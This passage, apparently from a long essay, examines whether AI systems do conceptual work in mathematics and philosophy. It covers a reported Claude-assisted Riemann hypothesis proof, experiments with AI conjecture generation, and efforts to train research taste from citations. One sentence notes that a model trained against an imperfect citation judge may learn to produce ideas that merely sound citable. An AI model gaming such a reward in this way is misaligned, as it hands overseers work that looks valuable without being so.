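2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sum exceed this limit somewhere, so there are no such zeros.
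3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none there either.

The first part contains the hard new estimate, and the other two are well understood. Even in the first part, number theorists have used many of the tools for decades. Tao thought a proof might need either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The later analyses support the second much better, and Rubinstein's account describes a surprising connection. Nobody has yet extracted a new general theory from the proof, but that could still change, since even the shortest version has tens of thousands of lines.

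Credit for the connection is hard to divide. In remarks reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compares Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge also had help from another AI result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, the day OpenAI released its manuscripts. Alpöge writes that he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He and Claude then had to find the missing ingredient. OpenAI's model had produced a usable idea, but recognizing the method behind it, as Alpöge did, is closer to conceptual work.

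He doesn't think the proof is in its final form. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote on X that the code "is full of garbage" and that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", because any real difficulty shows that mathematicians are currently setting things up the wrong way. If so, most of the conceptual work on it still lies ahead. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, took a similar view, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin."

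### A draft proof written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, appeared online. Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, starting in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he and his former adviser, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work. They released the draft early because they feared that staying silent would strengthen the belief that human creativity now depends on AI.

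Masullo derives a formula that links the positions of the zeros to arithmetic data, and wants to deduce from it where the zeros can be. Conrad called the approach completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, and credible without major gaps. But a note on page 522 is a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours, readers had also used AI models to find problems in the argument. Masullo said the paper wasn't fit for submission.

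If Masullo's approach works, there will be at least two very different routes to the Riemann hypothesis, one of which a person found alone. That would not make Claude's route less original. Masullo could explain his strategy long before he had a complete proof, and specialists could discuss it while he worked, whereas Alpöge and Claude had a complete proof before anyone, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. For someone who wants new concepts, an unfinished draft with an explained strategy could turn out to be as useful as a finished proof that no one can yet fully explain.

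### Whether anything has passed Gowers's test

Gowers's standard depends on what surprises him, but readers can still compare later results with his description of the cap-set proof. The quasi-Riemann proof went far beyond the old bounds and set off a flurry of papers. It was less surprising, because the experts who studied it recognized so many of its ideas.

Another candidate is Alpöge and Claude's answer to a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. The question was whether one can label its points with triples of complex numbers, region by region, so that the labels fit together smoothly. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that this was impossible, but Claude found a way to do it. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago, who has written a clearer version of the argument, expects mathematicians to generalize the construction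 into "a little bit of a zoo". So far the construction is mainly a remarkable example, of the kind Gowers already thought AI was good at finding.

The Riemann proof is the best candidate for an AI proof that contains new ideas. It goes as far beyond earlier bounds as possible, and Keating, who had just seen the quasi-Riemann proof, found its ingredients unfamiliar. Nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math extended the method to further families of zeta functions, using three outside theorems that its Lean code assumes without proof.

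Alpöge chose the strategy, however, whereas Gowers asked for a proof that an AI had come up with. A flurry of activity is also weaker evidence than it was in 2016, when people had to understand the new technique to write any follow-up paper. AI can now write many of those papers. It would be better evidence if mathematicians used chains of theta lifts on problems that have little to do with the zeta function, but two weeks is too soon to expect that.

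Gowers also hopes for methods that seem beautiful and natural in hindsight. The six-page explanation is a promising start, but the full argument is still too long for many people to judge.

### How AI and human accounts differ

The evidence from individual cases depends on what a few experts noticed. To look for a more general pattern, *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares AI accounts of 11 problems, including unit distances and Navier–Stokes, with 58 human papers on the same problems. Most of the AI results are solutions.

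Ding trained programs to recognize six features of research writing. For example, Ding trained one to distinguish papers about open problems from ordinary research papers, then used it to estimate how much each text resembled the first group. Ding matched each AI account with up to five human papers of similar length and weighted every problem equally. The table shows the differences between the AI and human scores, measured in standard deviations of the human papers' scores. Positive numbers mean the AI accounts scored higher.

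| Feature of the text | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connections between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

This fits the cases above quite well. The AI accounts connect fields and settle problems, while the human papers do more to explain a method and suggest further questions. Leaving out any one problem doesn't reverse any of the differences.

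But the evidence is thin. Two problems, Navier–Stokes and the related Euler equations, account for 35 of the 58 human papers, and five problems have only one human paper each. A single paper has no standard deviation, so those five comparisons are hard to interpret. The main analysis also relies partly on structured summaries of the AI work. When Ding used the complete AI texts, which were available for five problems, the differences stayed in the same direction, but only the difference in generality was clearly distinguishable from zero.

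The scores also measure wording, and a text can contain an important new idea without presenting it as a method. Lamzouri, for example, found the mechanism in Claude's proof about the zeta function hard to see but worth extracting. A company that has just solved a famous problem will also write more about the solution than someone whose paper left the problem open. A fairer comparison would be between AI and human solutions to equally famous problems.

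### Whether recombination counts as novelty

In most of these cases, experts found that the proof combined known ideas in a new way. A common response is that people usually come up with something new the same way. Schneier on Security counts choosing the right direction and recognizing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, but said in August that AI had not yet built a substantial new conceptual framework.

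Hindsight can make a new combination look more obvious than it was. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, Patel recalls that Thomas Huxley read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and exclaimed how stupid it was not to have thought of that. Natural selection is still considered an original idea. Experts may be making the same mistake when they say that a person with the right hint could have found an AI proof, because finding the hint was part of the achievement.

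Patel also suggests that the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked rather like a language model. For two decades Kepler tried to relate the planets' orbits to musical harmonies and geometric solids, and most of what he tried was wrong. But he did find the correct relation between a planet's distance from the sun and the length of its year, which later helped Newton find the law of gravity. On this view, AI could make deep discoveries by trying many combinations and keeping those that work.

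Tao answers that somebody has to find out which ones work. Kepler had only about six data points for this relation. Johann Bode later fitted a rule to the planets' distances in much the same way, and the discoveries of Uranus and Ceres seemed to confirm it. But Neptune's distance didn't fit, and Bode's rule proved to be a coincidence. A proof checker protects AI from this kind of mistake in mathematics. But like Collas, Tao thinks an idea's value also depends on what people later do with it.

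He also points out that progress often comes from giving up an assumption rather than from adding an idea. Astronomers had to stop believing that the Earth stands still, and biologists had to stop believing that species never change. OpenAI's model did something similar on a small scale in the unit distance problem, when it pursued a possibility that most experts had dismissed. But Erdős's question already allowed for either answer, so the model didn't have to give up anything in the question itself, as a person sometimes must to find a better one.

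## Whether AI can pose good problems and learn research taste

Computer programs have been proposing concepts and conjectures for half a century. In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that started from about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and used a few hundred rules of thumb to modify them and look for patterns. AM arrived at the prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat thought this was because its rules suited the concepts it had started with, and it couldn't write new rules for the concepts it had made since. Later programs were more specialized. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions Graffiti, which found patterns in networks that later proved useful in chemistry, and the Ramanujan Machine,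 which proposed surprisingly simple formulas for mathematical constants. But such programs usually search a class of equations or expressions that a person has fixed in advance, so they can't find a question outside it.

A language model has no such restriction and can write a conjecture about anything, but it is hard to tell which ones are good. In June 2026 Burtsev and colleagues reported that most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that experts still have to pick out the rest. Three experiments from 2026 tried to do better.

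### Conjectures that extend known theorems

New theorems often modify old ones, for example by dropping an assumption or moving to a new setting. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had an AI agent map these changes before proposing a change of its own. The agent worked like this:

1. It received one research paper, the seed, and recorded the main theorems. Each entry listed the setting, the assumptions, the conclusion and the source.
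2. It followed the paper's references back to earlier theorems, and later citations forward to newer ones.
3. Where one theorem built on another, it linked the two and noted what had changed and what new idea the change had needed. The software would not open another paper until the agent had recorded the last one.
4. When a chain of changes suggested a next step, the agent wrote down a candidate conjecture and searched for signs that someone had already proved or posed it.
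5. It chose one candidate as its final conjecture.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and had $7 and an hour for each of 30 seed papers. A second agent had the same model, tools and budget but no prescribed method. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using one model and doesn't show how either compares with a mathematician.

Three other models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) refereed every conjecture, looking for counterexamples and earlier publications. A model from a different company checked each serious objection. The three models then compared the two conjectures for each seed paper, once in each order. The overall row counts a preference only if a model made the same choice both times, while the other rows count the two orders separately.

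| Criterion | Preferred the theorem-mapping agent | Preferred the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50 | 29 |
| Significance | 103 | 54 |
| Insight | 96 | 57 |
| Ambition | 90 | 50 |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 |
| Clarity | 16 | 19 |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 |

Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the theorem-mapping agent's conjecture 63% of the time. Three judges reading the same pair of conjectures aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper only once, the preference was still 63% but no longer statistically significant. A mathematician who wrote or co-wrote 12 of the seed papers also compared the pairs for those papers without knowing which agent produced which conjecture, and preferred the theorem-mapping agent's conjecture for eight of them.

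The advantage seems to come from comparing theorems rather than from finding better papers. When a new agent without a map had to use the same papers, the judges still preferred the original agent's conjecture by 29 to 16, with 11 ties. Giving map-building agents a different set of papers made almost no difference.

One of the seed papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. Some positions are lost for the player whose turn it is, if the opponent plays well. Apart from two empty piles, the smallest are 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and 6 and 10. The *n*th pair is *n*φ and *n*φ², both rounded down, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618.

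The seed paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions in Wythoff Nim as wins or losses, the losing positions further out eventually follow the original pattern, shifted by a whole number. Both agents investigated whether this also holds for *m*-Wythoff Nim, a family of related games, and found by simulation that whole-number shifts don't fit. The agent without a map then returned to ordinary Wythoff Nim and proposed a refinement of the original theorem.

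The other agent recorded the failure and kept following references. Two steps from the seed, it found a 2009 theorem showing that a restricted set of changes to *m*-Wythoff games produces fractional shifts. It worked out a formula for the shifts and checked it against the theorem and random examples. It finally conjectured that every finite change to every *m*-Wythoff game shifts the pattern by an amount the formula gives, with very few exceptions. The number of exceptions among the first K positions would grow no faster than the logarithm of K.

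This conjecture is respectable because it is precise, has some supporting evidence, and includes both earlier theorems as special cases. But it needs no new concept, and a specialist who knew both papers might well have asked the same question. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors extensions of known theorems and may miss unexpected phenomena or links between distant fields.

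John von Neumann worried about a similar tendency in human mathematics. In a 1947 essay, quoted in Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), he warned that a subject far from its empirical origins may follow "the line of least resistance" and split into many insignificant branches. He thought people with exceptionally good taste could prevent this. An agent that can extend any theorem by one step for $7 makes such branches much cheaper to produce.

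### Conjectures with part of a proof attached

Mathematicians usually want a problem that is unsolved but not hopeless. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to produce such problems by developing each conjecture together with a "mechanism", a partial argument for or against it.

Their system starts from research papers or from a broad description of an open problem. One agent identifies the closest known result and suggests an advance beyond it. Explorer agents then look for mechanisms, critic agents check them, and the explorers revise the conjecture based on what the mechanisms can and can't establish. If the mechanisms appear to settle the whole conjecture, the system removes it from the list of open problems. It keeps a conjecture if the mechanisms supply a substantial part of the argument and leave one to three precisely stated gaps. Before the system accepts a conjecture,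 another agent that hasn't seen the mechanisms tries to prove it, refute it or find a fault in its wording.

Long and colleagues illustrate this with algorithms that search step by step for a function's lowest point. Where each step lands depends on the chosen measure of distance. Suppose someone replaces this measure with a slightly different one. If the first measure has curvature of at least μ, and the curvatures of the two measures differ by at most ε, a short argument shows that the distance between the two landing points is at most ε/μ times the length of the new step. With μ = 2, ε = 0.1 and a new step of length 1, the points are at most 0.05 apart.

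However, the assumptions about curvature hold only inside a certain region, so the mechanism proves the bound only if both landing points are there. The system records this condition as a gap. It can look for another mechanism to close the gap, perhaps by limiting the size of the steps, or leave it as the open part of the problem.

Long and colleagues tested whether the system could find conclusions that people had thought worth publishing. They chose 20 papers from after 2023, and for each one they gave the system an anonymized summary of seven earlier papers and let it propose up to three conjectures. An evaluator took the conjecture closest to the paper's actual result and scored the match out of 100. The system averaged 69, and a simpler system that drafted conjectures and then criticized and revised them five times averaged 48. On the central claim alone, the averages were 21 and 15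 out of 30.

Like Patel's proposed relativity test, this depends on knowing the right answer beforehand. People selected the seven papers because they were relevant to the hidden result, and that selection had already narrowed the choice of question considerably. The newer papers may also have been in the underlying language model's training data, which could have raised both scores.

The system also produced 100 new conjectures, 92 from the literature and eight from broad open problems. Long and colleagues gave an automatic prover called QED each conjecture, without its mechanisms, and up to five hours to resolve it. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to the difficulty of the mathematics and the other ten to faults such as missing assumptions or ambiguous wording. They conclude that 90 of the conjectures work as standalone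 problems.

That is good evidence that AI can write well-posed problems, but hardly any evidence that the problems are worth solving. The question of whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7 is also precise, and QED could not settle it in five hours, but no one has a reason to care about the answer.

### A search for major conjectures

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, had the more ambitious goal of finding problems whose solution could reorganize a whole area of mathematics, as people expected of the Riemann hypothesis. They prompted OpenAI's GPT Pro to look for areas with partial results and unexplained regularities, and told it not to reuse the form of famous conjectures. GPT Pro produced 20 candidates and scored each out of ten for how fundamental, new and significant it was. A script translated each candidate into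 Lean.

The highest-rated candidate, with 8.5 on each of the three scores, concerns random constraint problems, in which one must choose values for many variables so that a random collection of rules holds. As the number of rules grows, known algorithms stop finding solutions, solutions stop existing, and proofs that none exist change in difficulty, each at a different point. According to the candidate, these thresholds all come from one object. The object describes which choices at the edge of a small neighborhood of variables can be extended to the inside, and how this changes for larger neighborhoods.

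Explaining several thresholds at once would be valuable, and this candidate is more like a proposal for a theory than the Wythoff conjecture is. But its statement is only that the thresholds depend on abrupt changes in the "corresponding" mathematical operator. To work on it, a mathematician would first have to decide exactly what this operator is, which is most of the conceptual work.

All 20 candidates passed the Lean checks. Each was valid code, Lean's library search found no existing theorem that settled it, and an automatic tactic couldn't prove it. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the candidates are new and nontrivial. But the Lean statements they print contain almost no mathematics. In the one about thresholds, anything with properties labeled "C013.proxy_object", "C013.invariant.0" and so on also has a relation labeled "C013.relation". Failing to prove this is not evidence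 about the conjecture it is supposed to represent.

The list of candidates shows how little the Lean checks can detect. Two of the 20, titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", passed every check, although neither title names a conjecture and GPT Pro gave both 2 out of 10 on every score. GPT Pro's scores are more informative, since they at least separate these two from the others, but Wong and colleagues didn't compare the scores with a mathematician's opinion or test the method against a simpler one.

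None of these three evaluations tracked what mathematicians later did with the conjectures, and Kambhamettu and colleagues say that nobody has proved any of theirs. Mathematicians have taken up questions that came from closer collaboration with AI. Burtsev and colleagues describe how, in 2021, AI helped researchers narrow a broad hypothesis about knots to one exact conjecture, which people then proved. In 2022, researchers using AI to analyze elliptic curves noticed that certain averages rise and fall in waves, which they named murmurations. In both cases people chose what to study, and in the second they also recognized that the pattern was interesting.

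### Why nobody has a good test

Abouzaid and colleagues, who organize First Proof, would be natural people to test whether AI can pose good problems. But in June they had no "concrete proposals" for such a test, and their October round again graded only solutions.

*Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the answer to a problem that someone else has posed. It collected 457 mathematics problems and removed the answers from the wording, so that "Show that there are at least 1991 red points" became "What is the minimum number of red points?" Models then had to supply the answer while translating the problem into Lean. GPT-4.1, now an old model, included the correct answer in its translation 79% of the time when it was given the answer, and 27% of the time when it had to find it. Guessing an answer before proving it is a real part of research, like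 guessing *n*² in the proof about odd numbers, but the benchmark doesn't test whether models can pose good problems.

In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson said he doesn't expect a benchmark for good conjectures, because a benchmark needs a criterion that lets everyone see whether a model has succeeded. OpenAI could announce that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture because nobody could dispute what that meant. If the company announced that a model had come up with a really good conjecture, it would have to add that everyone thinks it is good. Sanderson expects the evidence to come instead from conversations among mathematicians, who would begin to say that talking to a model had helped them decide what to work on, as well as solve the problems they already had.

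Even expert opinion can take a long time to settle. Patel suggested in the interview that the "verification loop" on a concept can last a hundred years, and Sanderson agreed, citing the history of group theory. By the sixteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four, and they spent the next two centuries looking for a formula for degree five. Joseph-Louis Lagrange then asked instead what happens to an expression when one rearranges its letters.

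Rearranging the four letters in (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) in all 24 ways produces only three different expressions, because swapping the letters within a bracket, or swapping the two brackets, changes nothing. Lagrange saw that this is why one can reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Extending the method to degree five would require an expression in five letters whose 120 rearrangements produce only three or four different results, and no such expression exists.

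Lagrange didn't prove that a formula for degree-five equations was impossible, so he had no result to show that he had asked the right question. Sanderson adds that most mathematicians of the time cared more about applications to physics. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved the impossibility and Évariste Galois developed the ideas about symmetry that became group theory. The academy in Paris rejected Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Much later, group theory became important in physics and cryptography.

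As with Thurston's geometrization conjecture, an early panel of experts might have given these ideas low marks. But recognition doesn't always take a century. Sanderson notes that people could see right away that general relativity was a good theory. A test based on expert opinion would identify some good concepts and miss others, and nobody would know how many it had missed until much later.

The computer scientist Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, suggested a criterion that doesn't rely on opinion. He finds it remarkable when an established theorem in one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs, and suspects this happens because the people who proved it had good taste. He called this almost the only sure sign that a line of research was worthwhile, although plenty of good research never shows it. The criterion has the same drawback as Sanderson's example, because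 the second field may not need the theorem for decades.

### Learning taste from citations

Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on old papers, because later researchers have already shown which of them were useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They measure the impact of a paper *p* by the citations it can expect:

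I(*p*) = E[c₁(*p*)] + E[c₂(*p*)] + E[c₃(*p*)] + …

Here E is the expected value, c₁(*p*) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(*p*) is the number in the second, and so on without end. A model has good judgment, in this sense, if it can usually tell which of two papers from the same field and period has the higher I. Since nobody can count future citations, the training data uses the citations papers have received so far.

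Tong and colleagues made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. They gave the model only titles and abstracts, and rewarded it with 1 for choosing the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. In testing, the model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A pair counted as correct only if both judgments were right, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

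| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, mathematics only | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Citations of papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Scores that reviewers gave papers at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on citations across all fields without this training. Learning to recognize famous authors or popular topics may explain some of the trained model's improvement, but not all of it, because the model still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs about similar topics.

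Some of what it learned also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. In 2022 another commenter on Woit's post speculated that a machine might one day have better taste than any person, because its very wide reading would cover what kinds of mathematics had proved useful in the past. The improvement on mathematics fits that idea but is small.

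Recognizing a promising paper is easier than thinking of one, so Tong and colleagues used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. Given a recent paper, this model wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three leading language models then compared the model's ideas from before and after training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time.

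Most of that improvement may have little to do with citations. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the new ideas still won 73% of the time. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so training with this judge produced about three quarters of the gain. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person rated the ideas or tried them out. The language models that evaluated the ideas may share the judge's preferences.

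Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, obtained a similar result with more than 100,000 computer science papers. They gave the model a research goal and compared its ideas with those researchers had published for the same goal. Training on citations raised the impact of the model's ideas, but that impact was again only an estimate. The study also covers only part of research taste, because the model did not choose the goal.

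The formula for I would give Lagrange due credit, since it adds up citations forever, but the training data can't, because it contains only citations made before training. A model trained on it will learn to prefer work that people take up quickly, often on topics that are already popular. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay in use longer. That is sensible, but it is how an investor might judge the work. As with any imperfect judge, training a model to score well with this one also risks teaching it to write ideas that merely sound citable.

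### Learning taste from experts or from shorter proofs

Another approach is to ask experts which questions they would pursue and train a model to make the same choices. *TIGER* (2026) applies this idea to the taste of individual researchers. Experts can explain their preferences and rate questions that nobody has worked on yet and that therefore have no citations. But their time is expensive, and a model that copies their choices will also copy their blind spots. A model trained on the choices of mathematicians in Lagrange's day would have recommended problems in physics. Published work is a cheaper source of expert choices, but it leaves out most of the questions people considered and dropped, much as published proofs leave out the dead ends that Gowers thinks a model needs to learn from.

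A third possibility, in mathematics, is to reward definitions that make later proofs shorter. Suppose a library contains 40 proofs of 100 lines each. Someone adds a definition and its basic properties, which take 300 lines, and this cuts each proof to 60 lines. The total falls from 4,000 lines to 2,700, so the definition earns a reward of 1,300. The calculation requires no judgment of taste, and Lean can check that the shorter proofs are correct. Bessis's best definitions would probably score well, since they reduced the proof of his theorem to a few pages.

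The measure would also reward mere abbreviations. If the same 50 lines appear in many proofs, giving them a name saves a lot of space without helping anyone understand them. Some of the best definitions don't shorten anything. Turing's definition of computation would have scored zero when he wrote it, because there was no earlier proof for it to shorten.

A developer could combine several signals so that each makes up for the faults of the others. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest training conjecture generators with feedback from proof attempts, searches for counterexamples, checks for novelty and expert preferences. They point out that the balance is hard to get right, because a system rewarded only for conjectures it can prove may produce only routine consequences of known theorems, while one rewarded only for ambition may make claims that are unlikely to be true. In their own experiment,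 the agent with the more ambitious conjectures also had the less plausible ones. Combining signals also wouldn't help with a concept like Lagrange's if all of them miss it for the same reason.

### What has changed since August

In 2022 a commenter on Woit's post who was working at OpenAI predicted that people would one day defend their place in mathematics by admitting that machines could tackle any problem as well as an olympiad gold medalist, but saying that they still lacked the taste of von Neumann and his friends. By August 2026 machines were well past olympiad problems, and OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Alberto, was making a similar point about Astra when he said it wasn't posing interesting new conjectures. Brown had every reason to praise the model, so his admission is more credible than the same remark from a skeptic, though it describes only one model at one time.

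A month later, after Claude had raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland was more favorable. He told Axios, for *AI is changing math* (2026), that the work showed AI could do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems" that people feed into it. The episode gives his view some support, because Jarred Sumner had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and Claude instead proved a different theorem that experts valued. Recognizing that a failed attempt has produced something worthwhile is part of research taste. Still, mathematicians had been trying to raise that proportion for decades, so Claude didn't have to discover that a higher one would be interesting.

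The November experiment with theorem maps is more directly relevant to Brown's statement, because the agents had to choose their own questions. It shows that a public model can now produce new, precise conjectures that build sensibly on the literature. It is harder to say whether the conjectures are interesting. The only human evidence is one mathematician's choice between two AI conjectures for each of 12 papers, and the mathematician may have preferred one without thinking either was worth a year's work.

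## Whether AI can make progress in philosophy

Almost all philosophy is conceptual work, so it tests the argument more directly than mathematics does. Success is also harder to define in philosophy. A language model can write text that reads like philosophy, and experts can judge its arguments to be good, without changing what anyone thinks about knowledge, free will or ethics. Most tests so far have measured how convincing the writing is or how experts rate it, and neither is enough to show progress in philosophy.

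### Writing that passes for philosophy

An early test, in 2023, used a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to imitate Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Researchers asked people to tell the model's answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's own. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how language models are changing research, trained experts did better than chance but less well than expected, and other readers found the task even harder.

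Models of that period could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Sounding like a philosopher evidently takes much less skill than reasoning like one, so fluent prose was never strong evidence of philosophical ability.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, remarks in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026) that AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one go. Strohmaier says in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. Weinberg notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) that some journals have been flooded with them, and that AI has also written referee reports.

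Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that the effort an expert puts into writing a text is some evidence that its view is worth thinking about. A model's text provides less of this evidence, even if the words are the same. Bessis makes a similar point about theorems, which used to be evidence that someone had found a new concept. The loss of such evidence is more serious in philosophy, because readers have no proof checker and must decide which of many plausible papers deserve a careful reading.

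### What experts think of the arguments

Yibo Meng of Tsinghua University and three colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI and human answers to philosophical questions. Over three years, they interviewed philosophers repeatedly and had them assess anonymized answers. According to their preprint, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), the philosophers rated AI texts above texts by human experts on every measure. AI texts averaged 4.6 for clarity and 3.8 for originality, compared with 4.2 and 3.6 for human texts. In interviews, however, the same philosophers insisted that only people could think originally.

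The study is small, and accounts of it differ. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, says that the published version had 16 participants and describes its quantitative part as ratings of how familiar they were with AI and how capable they thought it was, which is not a blind comparison of AI and human texts. With so few raters, a difference of 0.2 in originality would be weak evidence.

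The interviews may be more informative than the scores. As the philosophers recognized AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. They may have raised their standard because AI had met the old one, or they may have learned from the models that a clear and coherent text can lack a quality they had always assumed came with it. To test which explanation is right, philosophers would have to say what the quality is before seeing the next model's answers.

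*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), by contrast, reports that about 54% of evaluators preferred an argument written by a person, and 25% preferred one written by AI. The study compared only one pair of texts, so it is weak evidence about AI writing in general. Some evaluators who preferred the human text missed the logical structure of the AI text and mistook off-topic passages in the human one for smooth, coherent reasoning. If raters make mistakes like these, a high score for a philosophical argument may be poor evidence that the argument is good.

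AI has been tested more in ethics than in most other parts of philosophy. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that models can identify the morally relevant facts of a situation and weigh them at least as well as human experts. It also cites a 2025 finding that a model could rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. But it describes less favorable results from MoReBench, a benchmark that scored models' reasoning against human rubrics and found it still limited. The way testers question the models may explain part of the disagreement, since even some smaller models did well under better conditions.

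Recognizing what matters in a moral case is a philosophical skill that people often lack, but someone can do it perfectly within an existing moral theory without ever asking whether the theory is right. Being perceived as an expert is even weaker evidence of philosophical progress, because people may trust advice for its tone.

Models are also getting better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-5, for example, beat GPT-4.1. So general improvements seem to carry over to philosophical judgment, at least as far as human ratings can show. The paper tested this because there was reason to doubt it. Models learn from both good and bad philosophy, and safety training might discourage them from questioning widely accepted ideas, which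 philosophers often have to do.

This supports the premise that conceptual work draws on the same abilities as other work. A model that agrees with expert raters could also help developers train other models, although it would make mistakes, including the raters' own.

### An AI-written article in a leading journal

In July 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a doctoral student's "heavy-handed supervisor". He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts.

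Svensson (2026) says in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that AI wrote the entire article, a description that fits Goldstein's account less well. She says that the journal knew how he had produced it, and that he included a report on the process. The article lists him as its only author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors.

The episode shows that an AI system, under close supervision, can write most of a publishable paper. It is weaker evidence that AI can do conceptual work, since Goldstein had the idea and recognized the errors. The editors also knew they were taking part in an experiment, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted the same text from an unknown author.

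A competition announced in September should provide a more open test. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, organized it to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can inspect. Autonomous AI agents may enter if a person acts as their custodian. According to *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026), an agent called Clips generated an essay of about 2,300 words and then emailed Weinberg about its difficulty with the custodian rule.

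### Results that change what philosophers think

There appears to be no evidence that AI has changed philosophers' views. None of the studies above measured this, and even if Goldstein's article persuades people, they will be accepting a thesis that he supplied.

The philosopher David Wallace suggests a useful standard in the discussion under Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, an August 2026 post on the blog Leiter Reports. Wallace considers Dennett's book *Elbow Room* one of the best works on free will. If the book's value lies in its influence on readers and later discussion, then AI can do philosophy once it can produce texts of that quality. He says AI definitely can't do so now and guesses, with little confidence, that it won't soon.

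Influence takes time, so the lack of an AI-written *Elbow Room* isn't surprising. But some philosophical results spread quickly. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples, and most of his colleagues soon agreed that the definition was wrong. In a similar example, someone glances at a stopped clock at three o'clock, and by luck it shows three. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to *know* the time.

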